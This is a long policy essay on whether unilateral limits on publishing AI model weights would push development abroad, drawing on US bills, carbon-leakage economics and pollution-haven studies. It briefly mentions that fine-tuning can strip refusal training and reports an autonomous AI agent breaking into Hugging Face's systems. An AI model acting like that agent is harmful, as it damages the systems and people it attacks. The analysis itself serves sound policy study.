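# Would national limits on releasing AI model weights push development abroad?

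## Open weights, national restrictions and the relocation objection

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. Some governments are considering rules that would stop developers from publishing the weights of very capable models, or require them to get permission first. A common objection to a unilateral restriction, one that a single country adopts and others do not, is that it must fail because developers will move to a country without the rule, or developers already there will publish models just as good. Opponents of pollution and banking rules have made the same argument for decades, and economists have measured how far it was correct.

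### What publication allows

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the stored numbers that the model multiplies by at each layer. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions are good. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on advanced AI whose first version dates from July 2026, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted through training, that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output.

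Most of what a developer pays for ends up in the file of weights. Training a model takes large data centres and skilled staff, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running a model of that size takes expensive chips, though anyone can rent them.

Companies that keep their weights private sell access to models running on their own servers, so they can refuse a request, suspend an account, repair a fault or withdraw the model. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball distinguishes "open-weights release", which makes the parameters available for download, from "open-source release", which adds the code and the training data, and "hosted inference", which serves the model through a website or a programming interface.

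Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can use and modify the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Researchers can study its internal workings, a hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a small company can build a product without paying for each request. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, and a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

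Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can delete its own copy from the web but not the copies other people have downloaded. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public file-sharing network, where they stayed in circulation. This matters for the design of a rule because an official can order a company to switch off a hosted model at any time and expect the order to work, but the same order is only fully effective against an open-weight model before publication. After that, it can stop the developer, and perhaps domestic hosting companies, from supplying the model, but people who already have the file can keep using it and passing it on.

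### Four ways to restrict a release

The most direct form of restriction requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing model weights. A government can also keep releases lawful in general but give an official the power to forbid a particular one by emergency order. This burdens developers less but demands more of the government, which has to learn of the danger before the weights are uploaded.

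Liability makes a developer pay for certain harms after they occur. It does not prohibit release, but a developer who fears that cost may decide not to publish. The fear should be greater for open weights than for hosted models, because the publisher cannot monitor users, correct the model when problems appear, or end its exposure by withdrawing the model. The publisher's risk depends heavily on who counts as the developer of an altered copy. In Ball's draft, a person who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model becomes the developer of the modified version, which would move part of the risk away from the original publisher.

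Export licensing rules treat the transfer of a model to foreigners as an export. Publishing a model's weights online makes them available in every country at once, so a licence requirement that covers even a few destinations comes close to a ban on publishing. In June 2026, the United States applied export law to two of Anthropic's hosted models. This prompted a letter from members of Congress, which Rep. Liccardo's office published. China has drafted its own export controls on AI models.

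### The American bills of late 2026

Three bills in the US Congress, none of which is law, combine these forms. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave states free to pass stronger laws.

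Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of approval before release, since a developer would need a licence to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is a discussion draft that its sponsors released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which Hashim and colleagues describe as liability for a model that goes astray. For open weights, the more important question is probably whether a publisher would also be liable when a criminal downloads the weights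 and deliberately uses them to cause harm.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on private "independent verification organisations" to check developers' safety work, whereas SAFE relies on government testers.

The SAFE draft's timing weakens it, especially for open weights. The Secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Any weights that developers published in the meantime would stay public, whatever standards took effect later.

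The comparison in Transformer covers release in general, not the publication of weights specifically. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" without mentioning weights. A power to block release would presumably cover publishing weights, the most complete kind of release, but that depends on how the bill defines its terms. The original FRONTIER Act of July shows how definitions can settle the point. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits a download very well. It also lists the release of a model weight as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic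 risk.

The July text did not forbid open weights, but it attached duties to publishing them. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deployed a new or substantially modified model, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duty, review by a licensed verification organisation, would fall only on "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. A laboratory that gives its models away and earns little could therefore train a model above the computing threshold and still avoid that review. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict training and deployment by emergency order, according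 to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The revised bill may differ on any of these points.

A fourth attempt has made less progress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block releases. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

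Meanwhile, the executive branch has been approving releases without a statute. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, saw this as the start of a formal practice of government approval. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, noted in October that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write this practice into law.

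### The objection, premise by premise

Critics usually state the objection in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Developers who can build very capable models can move abroad, or developers already abroad can replace them.
2. The restriction gives them a reason to do so.
3. As a result, weights of the same capability become public anyway, as widely available and as dangerous as they would have been without the restriction.
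4. Therefore the restriction achieves nothing.

The "or" in the first premise joins two different claims. Relocation means that the regulated developer moves work, staff, investment or its legal seat to another country. Foreign substitution means that producers already abroad supply what the restricted ones no longer supply. Evidence against one does not rule out the other. Even if no AI company had ever left a country because of a safety rule, an American restriction could still fail if a Chinese laboratory published an equally capable model two months later. And if every foreign laboratory stopped publishing, an American company might still open an office in a permissive country and publish from there.

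Premise 2 also means something different in the two cases. A company considering relocation must weigh the cost of moving against the benefit of being allowed to publish. If a rule covers only the publication of weights, the company can still train models at home and sell hosted access to them. The benefit of moving may therefore be modest for a firm that relies on such sales and much larger for one whose business depends entirely on open release. A rule that also covers internal use, as the SAFE draft does, gives a stronger reason to leave. For foreign developers, the premise may be unnecessary if they already intend to publish for reasons unrelated to the restriction.

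Moving abroad may not free a developer from national limits. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defined a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model. Under that wording, a company that moved its headquarters abroad but kept selling to Americans would seem to remain covered. The EU's power to restrict models on its market likewise does not depend on where the developer is based. It is harder to regulate a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in the country and only posts its model weights online.

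Most of the dispute is about premise 3, because "as available and as dangerous" is a demanding standard. The replacement might come later, be less capable, or have better safeguards. If an American developer holds back a model in January and a foreign one publishes its equal in July, the restriction has still had some effect, because it delayed the release by six months. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. For example, software companies could use the held-back model to find and repair security flaws before attackers had it. If nobody did anything of the kind, the delay would be worth much less.

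Some critics go further and argue that the restricting country ends up worse off, because it loses industry and influence over how others build AI in return for a small gain in safety. Showing that a restriction causes a short delay does not refute this argument, which depends on whether the safety gain outweighs the losses. Assessing it requires evidence on both.

### Who makes the argument, and one reply

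OpenAI has made versions of the relocation objection for years. In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave the European Union if the rules there proved too strict. Within days he said that it had no plans to leave. He had threatened to withdraw a service from a market, not to relocate development, which OpenAI did mainly in San Francisco. In March 2025 the company told the White House that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" if individual American states wrote their own AI rules. The phrase normally means moving an activity to a country with laxer rules, but OpenAI's worry was closer to foreign substitution, in which American firms would stay where they were and bear a regulatory burden that their Chinese rivals did not.

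Other companies have taken sides on open weights. Nvidia organised an open letter on the subject in July 2026, which Anthropic did not sign. Both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips that downloaded models run on and Anthropic sells access to private models that compete with free ones.

Politicians have used the competitive argument more broadly. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 but Congress did not enact, warned that without it the United States would lose an AI arms race to China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) treats the moratorium proposal as the high point of the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does not dispute that there is a race and accepts the aim of national security, but asks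 whether deregulation serves it.

He says the belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained by speed will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He disputes the first with figures from Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A lead that disappears so quickly does not justify lasting damage to safety. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets. He disputes the third because he expects deregulation to spread tools for cyberattacks and disinformation soon, then assistance with biological weapons, and in the long run AI systems that nobody controls.

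This is a strong answer to the claim that regulation throws away a durable lead, but a much weaker one to the objection about published weights. A short lead even supports that objection. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, they can also publish its equivalent within months, so an American restriction will delay the release of that capability only briefly. Someone who accepts Abiri's figures should worry less about relocation, because developers have little lasting advantage to protect by moving abroad, and more about foreign models replacing restricted American ones.

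His second point bears directly on relocation, but the evidence he cites supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. As he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That is evidence against an exodus of firms, but it does not show that investment moves toward the stricter country. The firms in those studies also made goods that had to be shipped across borders, unlike model weights.

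## How leakage works and how to measure it for something that can be copied

Climate economists have a standard way to express how much of one country's effort is lost abroad. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations panel on climate science, defines the leakage rate as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them:

leakage rate = increase abroad ÷ reduction at home

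Suppose a rule cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes, and steelmakers elsewhere respond by producing more and emitting an extra 30 tonnes. The leakage rate is 30%, and the net cut is 70 tonnes. At 100%, the rule has moved emissions abroad without reducing the world total. Above 100%, it has raised the total, which can happen if production shifts to dirtier factories. A rate below zero means that emissions also fell abroad.

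The numerator includes only increases that the rule causes. A foreign steelworks that would have emitted the same amount without the rule adds nothing to leakage.

### The channels, and their counterparts for weights

The most familiar channel for leakage is lost market share. A carbon price raises a steelmaker's costs, some of its customers switch to a foreign rival, and the rival makes more steel. With model weights, the equivalent is foreign substitution, where people who would have downloaded the home developer's model download a foreign one instead. But unlike a steelmaker, which has to burn more coal to supply new customers, a developer can supply extra downloads without making anything more. Extra downloads of a model that was already public are therefore weak evidence of whether a restriction failed. It matters more whether the gap in the market leads a foreign developer to publish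 a model it would otherwise have kept private or finished later.

Firms can also redirect investment. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) cites a distinction from Graichen and colleagues (2008) between operational leakage, in which a firm soon cuts output at home and raises it elsewhere, and investment leakage, in which it stops expanding or renewing its plants at home. In AI, investment leakage would mean that the next data centre, research office or start-up goes to a permissive country. That would do little to speed up a foreign equivalent of a model that is ready today, but it could help foreign developers with models that are still years away.

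A multinational can shift output between plants it already owns. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues expected such firms to react more strongly than others because they have already paid to set up in several countries. For an AI company with a foreign subsidiary, the transfer is technically easy, since one office sends a file and another uploads it. The company can easily use the subsidiary to avoid a rule that covers only uploads from home territory, but not if the rule binds the company wherever it uploads from or if export law covers sending the file.

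Leakage also happens through fuel prices. When a large group of countries burns less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more. *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2007) presents two simple models, one in which countries compete to sell energy-intensive goods and one in which they share a single energy market. The energy-market model better matched the large simulations other economists had run. If the world's supply of fuel is fixed in that model, other countries burn all the fuel one country saves, and leakage is 100%.

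Published weights have no such price effect. Commey (2026) calls them "non-rival" in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, meaning that one person's copy leaves no less for anyone else, so fewer downloads at home would free nothing for users abroad. The nearest equivalent involves the chips and engineers needed for training, which foreign laboratories might find easier to get if a restriction led home developers to train fewer models. This effect is probably small, because a rule that covers only publication gives developers less reason to cut back on training than a limit on training would.

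*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, includes two further channels. In the first, a carbon price changes people's real income and therefore what they buy, which has no obvious counterpart for model weights. In the second, called internal leakage, activity shifts to firms in the same country that the rule does not cover. An AI rule with a revenue or computing threshold could also cause internal leakage, but that would not move development abroad.

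### Negative leakage

A carbon price also gives firms a reason to develop cleaner methods. If foreign firms adopt those methods, their emissions fall even though no rule requires it. When Gerlagh and Kuik added these technology spillovers to a large model of the world economy, leakage became negative at moderate levels of spillover.

Stricter rules don't always cause more leakage. In the theoretical model that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues use, a low carbon price doesn't justify developing new technology, so firms only shift a little production abroad. A higher price makes the investment worthwhile, and the improved methods spread to the firm's plants abroad. At a still higher price, too little production remains in Europe to justify the investment, and leakage becomes positive again.

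*Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) describes another mechanism. When a taxed industry replaces carbon with clean inputs, it may draw those inputs away from other industries, which then shrink and pollute less. A similar effect is hard to find for model weights.

Technology spillovers have a counterpart in AI. If a regulator approved only models whose dangerous capabilities users could not easily restore by fine-tuning, home developers would have a reason to work out how to build such models, and foreign publishers could copy the method. They might choose not to, because the safeguard may not save them any money, whereas a cleaner way of making steel often does by using less energy.

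Dependence is a more promising source of negative leakage, because it requires no goodwill. Developers fine-tune one another's published models, copy their designs and train on their outputs. If companies in the home country stop publishing models, foreign developers who relied on them may slow down, though they could still train on the outputs of models that those companies offer as a hosted service.

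### Why the ratio fails for weights

If a rule cuts pollution by 100 tonnes at home but raises it by 30 tonnes abroad, we can subtract the 30 from the 100, because a tonne emitted abroad does as much damage as a tonne emitted at home. Published models can't be subtracted in this way, because one release can supply the whole world. Suppose a rule stops ten domestic developers from publishing ten similar models, and one foreign developer responds by publishing an equally capable model. Leakage is 10% if we count releases, but anyone who wanted one of the ten models can download the foreign one instead.

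Leakage counts only the foreign activity that the rule causes, which makes it even less suitable as a measure for model weights. If the foreign developer had planned its release all along, the rule caused no additional activity abroad. Leakage is then 0%, and by that measure the restriction worked perfectly, even though the capability is public from the day of the foreign release. A foreign model undoes a restriction on weights even if it would have appeared anyway, whereas a foreign steelworks that would have run anyway does not undo the home country's cut in emissions.

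Gerlagh and Kuik's model of competition in goods helps explain the difference. In that model, leakage reaches 100% when buyers do not care which country a product comes from and foreign producers can buy any amount of energy at the same price. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so weights resemble this extreme case as soon as an equivalent model is public abroad. Until then, there is no foreign supply, so a regulator needs to know when the equivalent will appear.

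### Release delay

A better measure for weights is release delay, the time that a restriction adds before weights of a given capability are public anywhere:

D = max(0, F − H)

H is the date the home developer would have published the weights without the rule. F is the earliest date anyone abroad publishes equally capable weights while the rule is in force. The "max" sets a floor of zero because the rule has nothing to delay if equally capable weights were public before H. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning when it says that a release adds very little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

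In a hypothetical example of the measure, a home developer would publish a model in month 0. Developers in country A would publish an equivalent in month 4, and developers in country B in month 11.

| Situation | A publishes | B publishes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home restricts alone | Month 4 | Month 11 | 4 months |
| A adopts the same restriction | Does not publish | Month 11 | 11 months |
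| Staff leave home for A and speed it up | Month 2 | Month 11 | 2 months |
| A had relied on home's releases and slows down | Month 6 | Month 11 | 6 months |

Even if nobody moves, the delay ends in month 4, because A already plans to release then. Staff who leave for A shorten the delay by two of those four months, a leakage rate of 50% when measured in time. A's dependence on home's releases lengthens the delay by two months, a leakage rate of minus 50%. The delay ends with the earliest foreign release, so slowing A can extend it only until B publishes. If A slowed down by ten months, the delay would be 11 months rather than 14.

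The floor hides the possibility that the rule makes the weights available sooner. If departing staff sped A up by five months, A would publish a month before the home developer would have without the rule. This is the counterpart of a leakage rate above 100%. It is probably rare, because the staff would have to help A overtake the laboratory they had just left.

Real release dates are uncertain, which tends to shorten the expected delay. In Commey's model, the closest published one to this measure, somebody can obtain an adequate substitute by several routes, including independent development, theft, training on a hosted model's outputs and a foreign release. The delay lasts until the first route succeeds. Each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any period, and the rates add up, so two independent routes with an average wait of 12 months each have a combined average wait of six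 months. A country facing many possible foreign publishers should therefore expect a shorter delay than the forecast for any one of them suggests.

"Equal capability" also needs a definition. Commey points out that one model can replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the same open model was four months behind closed ones on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. A regulator would need a separate D for each capability it worries about.

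Also, not everybody can use a model's weights on the day they are published. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after it began offering hosted access. It recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model. Anyone without that hardware, or the money to rent it, has to keep waiting after the release.

### What a delay is worth

AI developers have used delay as a safety measure since at least 2019, when OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compared holding back open release to keeping a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommended staged release because it gives society more time to adapt.

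In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that no policy can make this buffer permanent, because the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly. A government trying to block access to a capability permanently would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. She favours modest delays if governments use them to prepare, for example by helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

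Software repair gives the clearest idea of how much time is useful. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company and about 50 partners searched for security flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, though that figure presumably excludes the many not yet fixed. Flaws had become easy to find, but there were too few people to check and repair them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

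Users then have to install the repair. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a repair becomes available if that comes sooner. If maintainers fix a flaw in two weeks, researchers therefore publish it about two months after discovery. If the flaw runs to the limit, they publish it after three. In the invented example, a four-month delay is long enough for either case. The two months that remain after staff move to A are barely enough for the faster one, and leave no time to find the flaw. Halving a delay can therefore reduce its value by more than half.

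Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish in time. If defenders put protection in place at a rate μ per year, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate λ, and the delay lasts τ years, the chance that protection comes first is

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the delay lasts one year. The chance that defenders finish before the attackers and before the delay ends is about 11%, and an endless delay would barely raise it. If defenders also needed only three months, the chance would be about 50%. When defenders need two years, a government would therefore gain more by paying for repairs than by extending the restriction.

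A delay is somewhat useful even if nobody prepares during it, because it still postpones some attacks. It is useless if equally capable weights are already public. Uren (2026) took roughly this view of AI hacking skills in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. A delay also doesn't help against an attacker who has a substitute, such as a state that has stolen the weights or trained a comparable model itself.

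Such a restriction can even do harm if it keeps the model from defenders who have no other source. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial hosted models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey, who recounts the case, cautions that it does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in.

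Besides skilled attackers and professional defenders, Commey considers opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a free model if one were available but cannot steal weights or train their own. They have almost no other route to the capability, so a restriction holds them back for nearly the whole of D.

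## What studies of pollution havens have found

No country has restricted the publication of weights for long enough to show whether developers would leave. But pollution rules have differed between countries for more than fifty years, and economists have spent much of that time looking for factories that moved to escape them. They test two claims. The pollution haven effect is the claim that stricter environmental rules reduce a country's polluting production or investment relative to other countries, by any amount. The pollution haven hypothesis is the much stronger claim that differences in rules are large enough to decide where polluting industry locates.

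If a new pollution rule leads American manufacturers to import slightly more steel, that is a pollution haven effect. Evidence of this effect doesn't establish the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that most steelmaking would move to countries with lax rules.

Studies have mostly failed to support the pollution haven hypothesis. American manufacturing shifted towards cleaner industries between 1972 and 1994. Ederington, Minier and Levinson showed in 2004 that American imports had shifted the same way, which suggests that Americans had not simply started buying their dirtiest goods from abroad. They also showed that tariff cuts over the period had not affected polluting industries more than others. South Asia has weaker environmental rules than the rich countries it sells to, and some of its polluting exports have grown, which fits the hypothesis. But Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor, writing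 in ProMarket in 2026, report that this pattern weakened when they tested it with industry-level data. They attribute the growth at least as much to other causes, such as changes in demand and supply chains.

### Why early studies found so little

For a long time, economists struggled to find even the weaker effect. In a 1995 survey, Adam Jaffe and colleagues concluded that environmental rules imposed large costs on polluting industries without appreciably changing patterns of trade. A few researchers found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters, and some argued that this was because regulation pushes firms to innovate and so cut their costs. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Levinson and Taylor argued that these results came from flawed comparisons.

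Comparing countries at a single point in time can mislead, because heavy industry settles where it finds ore, energy and capital, and the countries that have these often have strict rules as well. In Levinson and Taylor's data, the United States tended to import polluting goods from Canada, a rich country with fairly tight regulation, and cleaner goods from Mexico. This was probably because Canada had the natural resources that polluting industries need and Mexico had plenty of labour for cleaner ones, but a simple comparison of the two might suggest that strict rules attract polluters.

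The usual measure of strictness, an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of the value it adds, can also mislead. Suppose a sector contains two equally large industries, one spending 1% on pollution control and the other 5%, so that the average is 3%. New rules double both figures, and the dirtier industry closes because it can't compete with imports. The sector's average falls to 2%, so the statistics show pollution costs falling as imports rise, even though the rules doubled costs for both industries.

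Levinson and Taylor dealt with the first problem by following each industry over time and comparing changes in its pollution costs with changes in its imports. Canada's ore deposits hardly changed from one year to the next, so they cannot explain why imports grew faster in some industries than in others.

To address the second problem, Levinson and Taylor needed an instrument, a variable that affects an industry's pollution costs but is otherwise unrelated to its trade. American states set much of the country's environmental policy, and different industries cluster in different states. For each industry, they calculated how much pollution other industries emitted each year in the states where it operated in 1977, and how incomes there changed. If chemical plants expand in a state and the state changes its air rules in response, a paper mill there faces different costs even though the market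 for paper hasn't changed.

They applied the method to about 130 manufacturing industries' trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. A 1% rise in an industry's pollution costs increased its net imports (imports minus exports) by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. Without the instruments, the estimates were 0.2% and 0.4%.

For the average industry, higher pollution costs added $14 million to net imports from Mexico over the period, while total trade with Mexico grew by $154 million. The figures for Canada were $79 million and $601 million. Regulation therefore accounted for roughly a tenth of the growth in trade, which is enough to confirm the pollution haven effect but far too little to support the pollution haven hypothesis.

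The same calculation attributes a much larger share of trade growth to regulation in the 20 industries whose pollution costs had risen most. For Mexico, it attributes $82 million of extra net imports to regulation, compared with trade growth of $143 million. For Canada, the figures are $453 million and $595 million. Levinson and Taylor caution that a relationship estimated from average industries may not hold for extreme ones. Their instruments also failed a standard statistical test of validity, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Still, in every alternative version they tried, the effect was larger than the estimate without instruments.

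Net imports rise both when an American company moves its plant to Mexico and when an existing Mexican company takes customers from an American one. Because these figures combine the two effects, separating them requires data on individual companies.

### Forecasts and measurements of carbon leakage

Carbon prices provide a more recent test. In an emissions trading system, a government limits total emissions and requires firms to hold a permit for every tonne they emit. Firms that need more permits buy them from firms with spare ones. Chen and colleagues searched two databases in May 2024 for research on leakage from these systems and found 79 suitable studies. They dropped 15 with a medium or high risk of bias, which left 41 modelling studies, most of them forecasts, and 23 that measured what happened after a scheme began.

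Twenty-five of the modelling studies gave leakage rates that could be compared. The average was about 27%, but individual estimates ranged from -8% to 90%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular scheme. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models did. Rates were also lower when a scheme covered more of the world's emissions or included measures such as border charges. The level of the carbon price made almost no difference.

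The measured effects look quite different. Chen and colleagues grouped the observational studies by what they had measured and calculated an average for each group:

| Outcome measured | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | -0.03 to 0.09 |
| Transfers of emissions inside firms | 4 | 0.04 | -0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity generation outside the scheme | 4 | 0.22 | -0.03 to 0.46 |
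| Investment outside the scheme | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

For goods trade and transfers inside firms, the average is close to zero and the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) includes zero, so the studies give no clear sign of leakage. For investment, the interval lies well above zero.

None of these averages is a leakage rate, so the last row does not mean that 107% of the reduction at home leaked abroad. The studies measured how much some outcome changed, such as the value of imports or the number of a firm's foreign subsidiaries, not how much of the reduction at home was offset by increases abroad. Opening a subsidiary might add a large amount of emissions abroad or almost none. The rows also use different units, so they don't show that investment leaks thirty times as much as trade.

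Each average also depends on three or four studies. The investment group contains 25 estimates, but several come from the same study and share its data and any flaws. The direction of the investment result is fairly convincing because studies of different countries agree on it, but the estimated size is of little use outside the original studies.

The small effect on goods trade does not refute the 27% forecast, because the two kinds of research partly measure different things. Many models include the fall in world fuel prices when one region burns less, which a study of company records or customs data cannot detect. Many models, however, leave out investment leakage because they assume that capital stays where it is.

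Some evidence of trade leakage also comes from policies other than emissions trading. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, mainly rich countries accepted emission limits. Aichele and Felbermayr, cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that those countries' imports from countries without limits came to contain about 8% more carbon as a result.

### What companies did

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied whether multinationals shift production between their existing plants. They used data from 2007 to 2014 on 1,122 multinationals, obtained from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects companies' emissions figures by country or region. The EU carbon market regulated 261 of these companies.

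For each company, the researchers calculated the share of its worldwide emissions that came from Europe. If regulated companies had been moving production out of Europe, their European share would have fallen compared with that of unregulated companies. The researchers found no sign of this, even among the companies the European Commission considered most at risk, and could rule out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies also reduced their emissions outside Europe, as one would expect if they used cleaner methods everywhere.

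This is good evidence against large transfers within companies. It can't show whether European firms lost customers to foreign rivals, because those rivals' emissions would not appear in the firms' accounts. Eight years is also short compared with the life of a steelworks, so a company could have kept its European plants running while planning to build the next one elsewhere.

Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, covered a much longer period and did find movement abroad. The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act set national limits for several air pollutants. Each year the federal government listed the counties that exceeded a limit, and polluting plants in those counties then faced much stricter requirements than similar plants elsewhere. Hanna could compare companies in the same industry that faced different rules because their American plants were in different counties,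 and could follow each company as its counties went on and off the list.

Between 1966 and 1999, the rules caused regulated multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Those percentages are relative to what the companies already had abroad. In a 2006 version of the paper, Hanna calculated that the increase equalled only about 0.6% of multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. Larger companies accounted for much of the increase.

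Regulation did not make companies more likely to start new foreign investments. Hanna suggests that they made fuller use of plants they already owned abroad, which would also explain why output rose more than assets. Heavily regulated companies also did not favour developing countries, where rules are usually weakest. A company choosing where to expand presumably cares about customers, suppliers and skilled workers as well as regulation.

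Hanna's estimate could be too low or too high as a guide to the effect of a national rule. Companies could escape the strictest requirements by moving to another American county, which they couldn't do if the same rules applied nationwide, so in this respect the figure is a lower bound. But the sample includes only companies that produced abroad at some point in those 33 years, so the result probably overstates how much the average American manufacturer would respond.

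Studies of investment under the EU carbon market also find a modest shift abroad. Borghesi and colleagues compared regulated Italian manufacturers with unregulated ones and found a weak increase in the number of new foreign subsidiaries and a larger increase in production at foreign subsidiaries. Koch and Basse Mama found that the market led only a small group of German multinationals to invest more outside Europe.

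Both studies covered the market's early years. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* (2022) examined regulated multinationals' foreign investment projects in the market's stricter third phase, from 2013 to 2020. It reports a pollution haven effect that moved both investment and emissions out of the area the market covered. This is the clearest European evidence that leakage can grow as rules tighten, and it fits the positive investment result in Chen and colleagues' review.

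Several Chinese cities and provinces ran trial carbon markets before the national one began. Permits cost only about $5 per tonne on average, yet studies in the review found that regulated firms directed investment to other parts of China and to foreign countries within three or four years. Some also shifted emissions to unregulated firms with the same owner. Moving to another province is much easier than moving to another country, which may explain part of the difference from Europe. But under Japan's regional carbon markets, in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, firms cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well as their regulated ones.

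### Electricity

Electricity generation can shift to places without a carbon price even if no company moves. A group of northeastern US states runs a carbon market for power stations called the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, and California has a carbon market of its own. Both areas share power lines with states that have no carbon price. When a power station inside one of these markets becomes more expensive to run, a utility can buy electricity from one outside it, often within the same day, and customers receive the same product.

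Fell and Maniloff's 2018 study, one of those that Chen and colleagues reviewed, found that the northeastern scheme increased imports, mainly from nearby gas-fired power stations. Chen and colleagues' averages across studies are consistent with this finding. The average effect on generation outside the schemes was 0.39 for sources other than coal, although the interval, -0.05 to 0.83, includes zero. For coal it was only 0.05, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.09.

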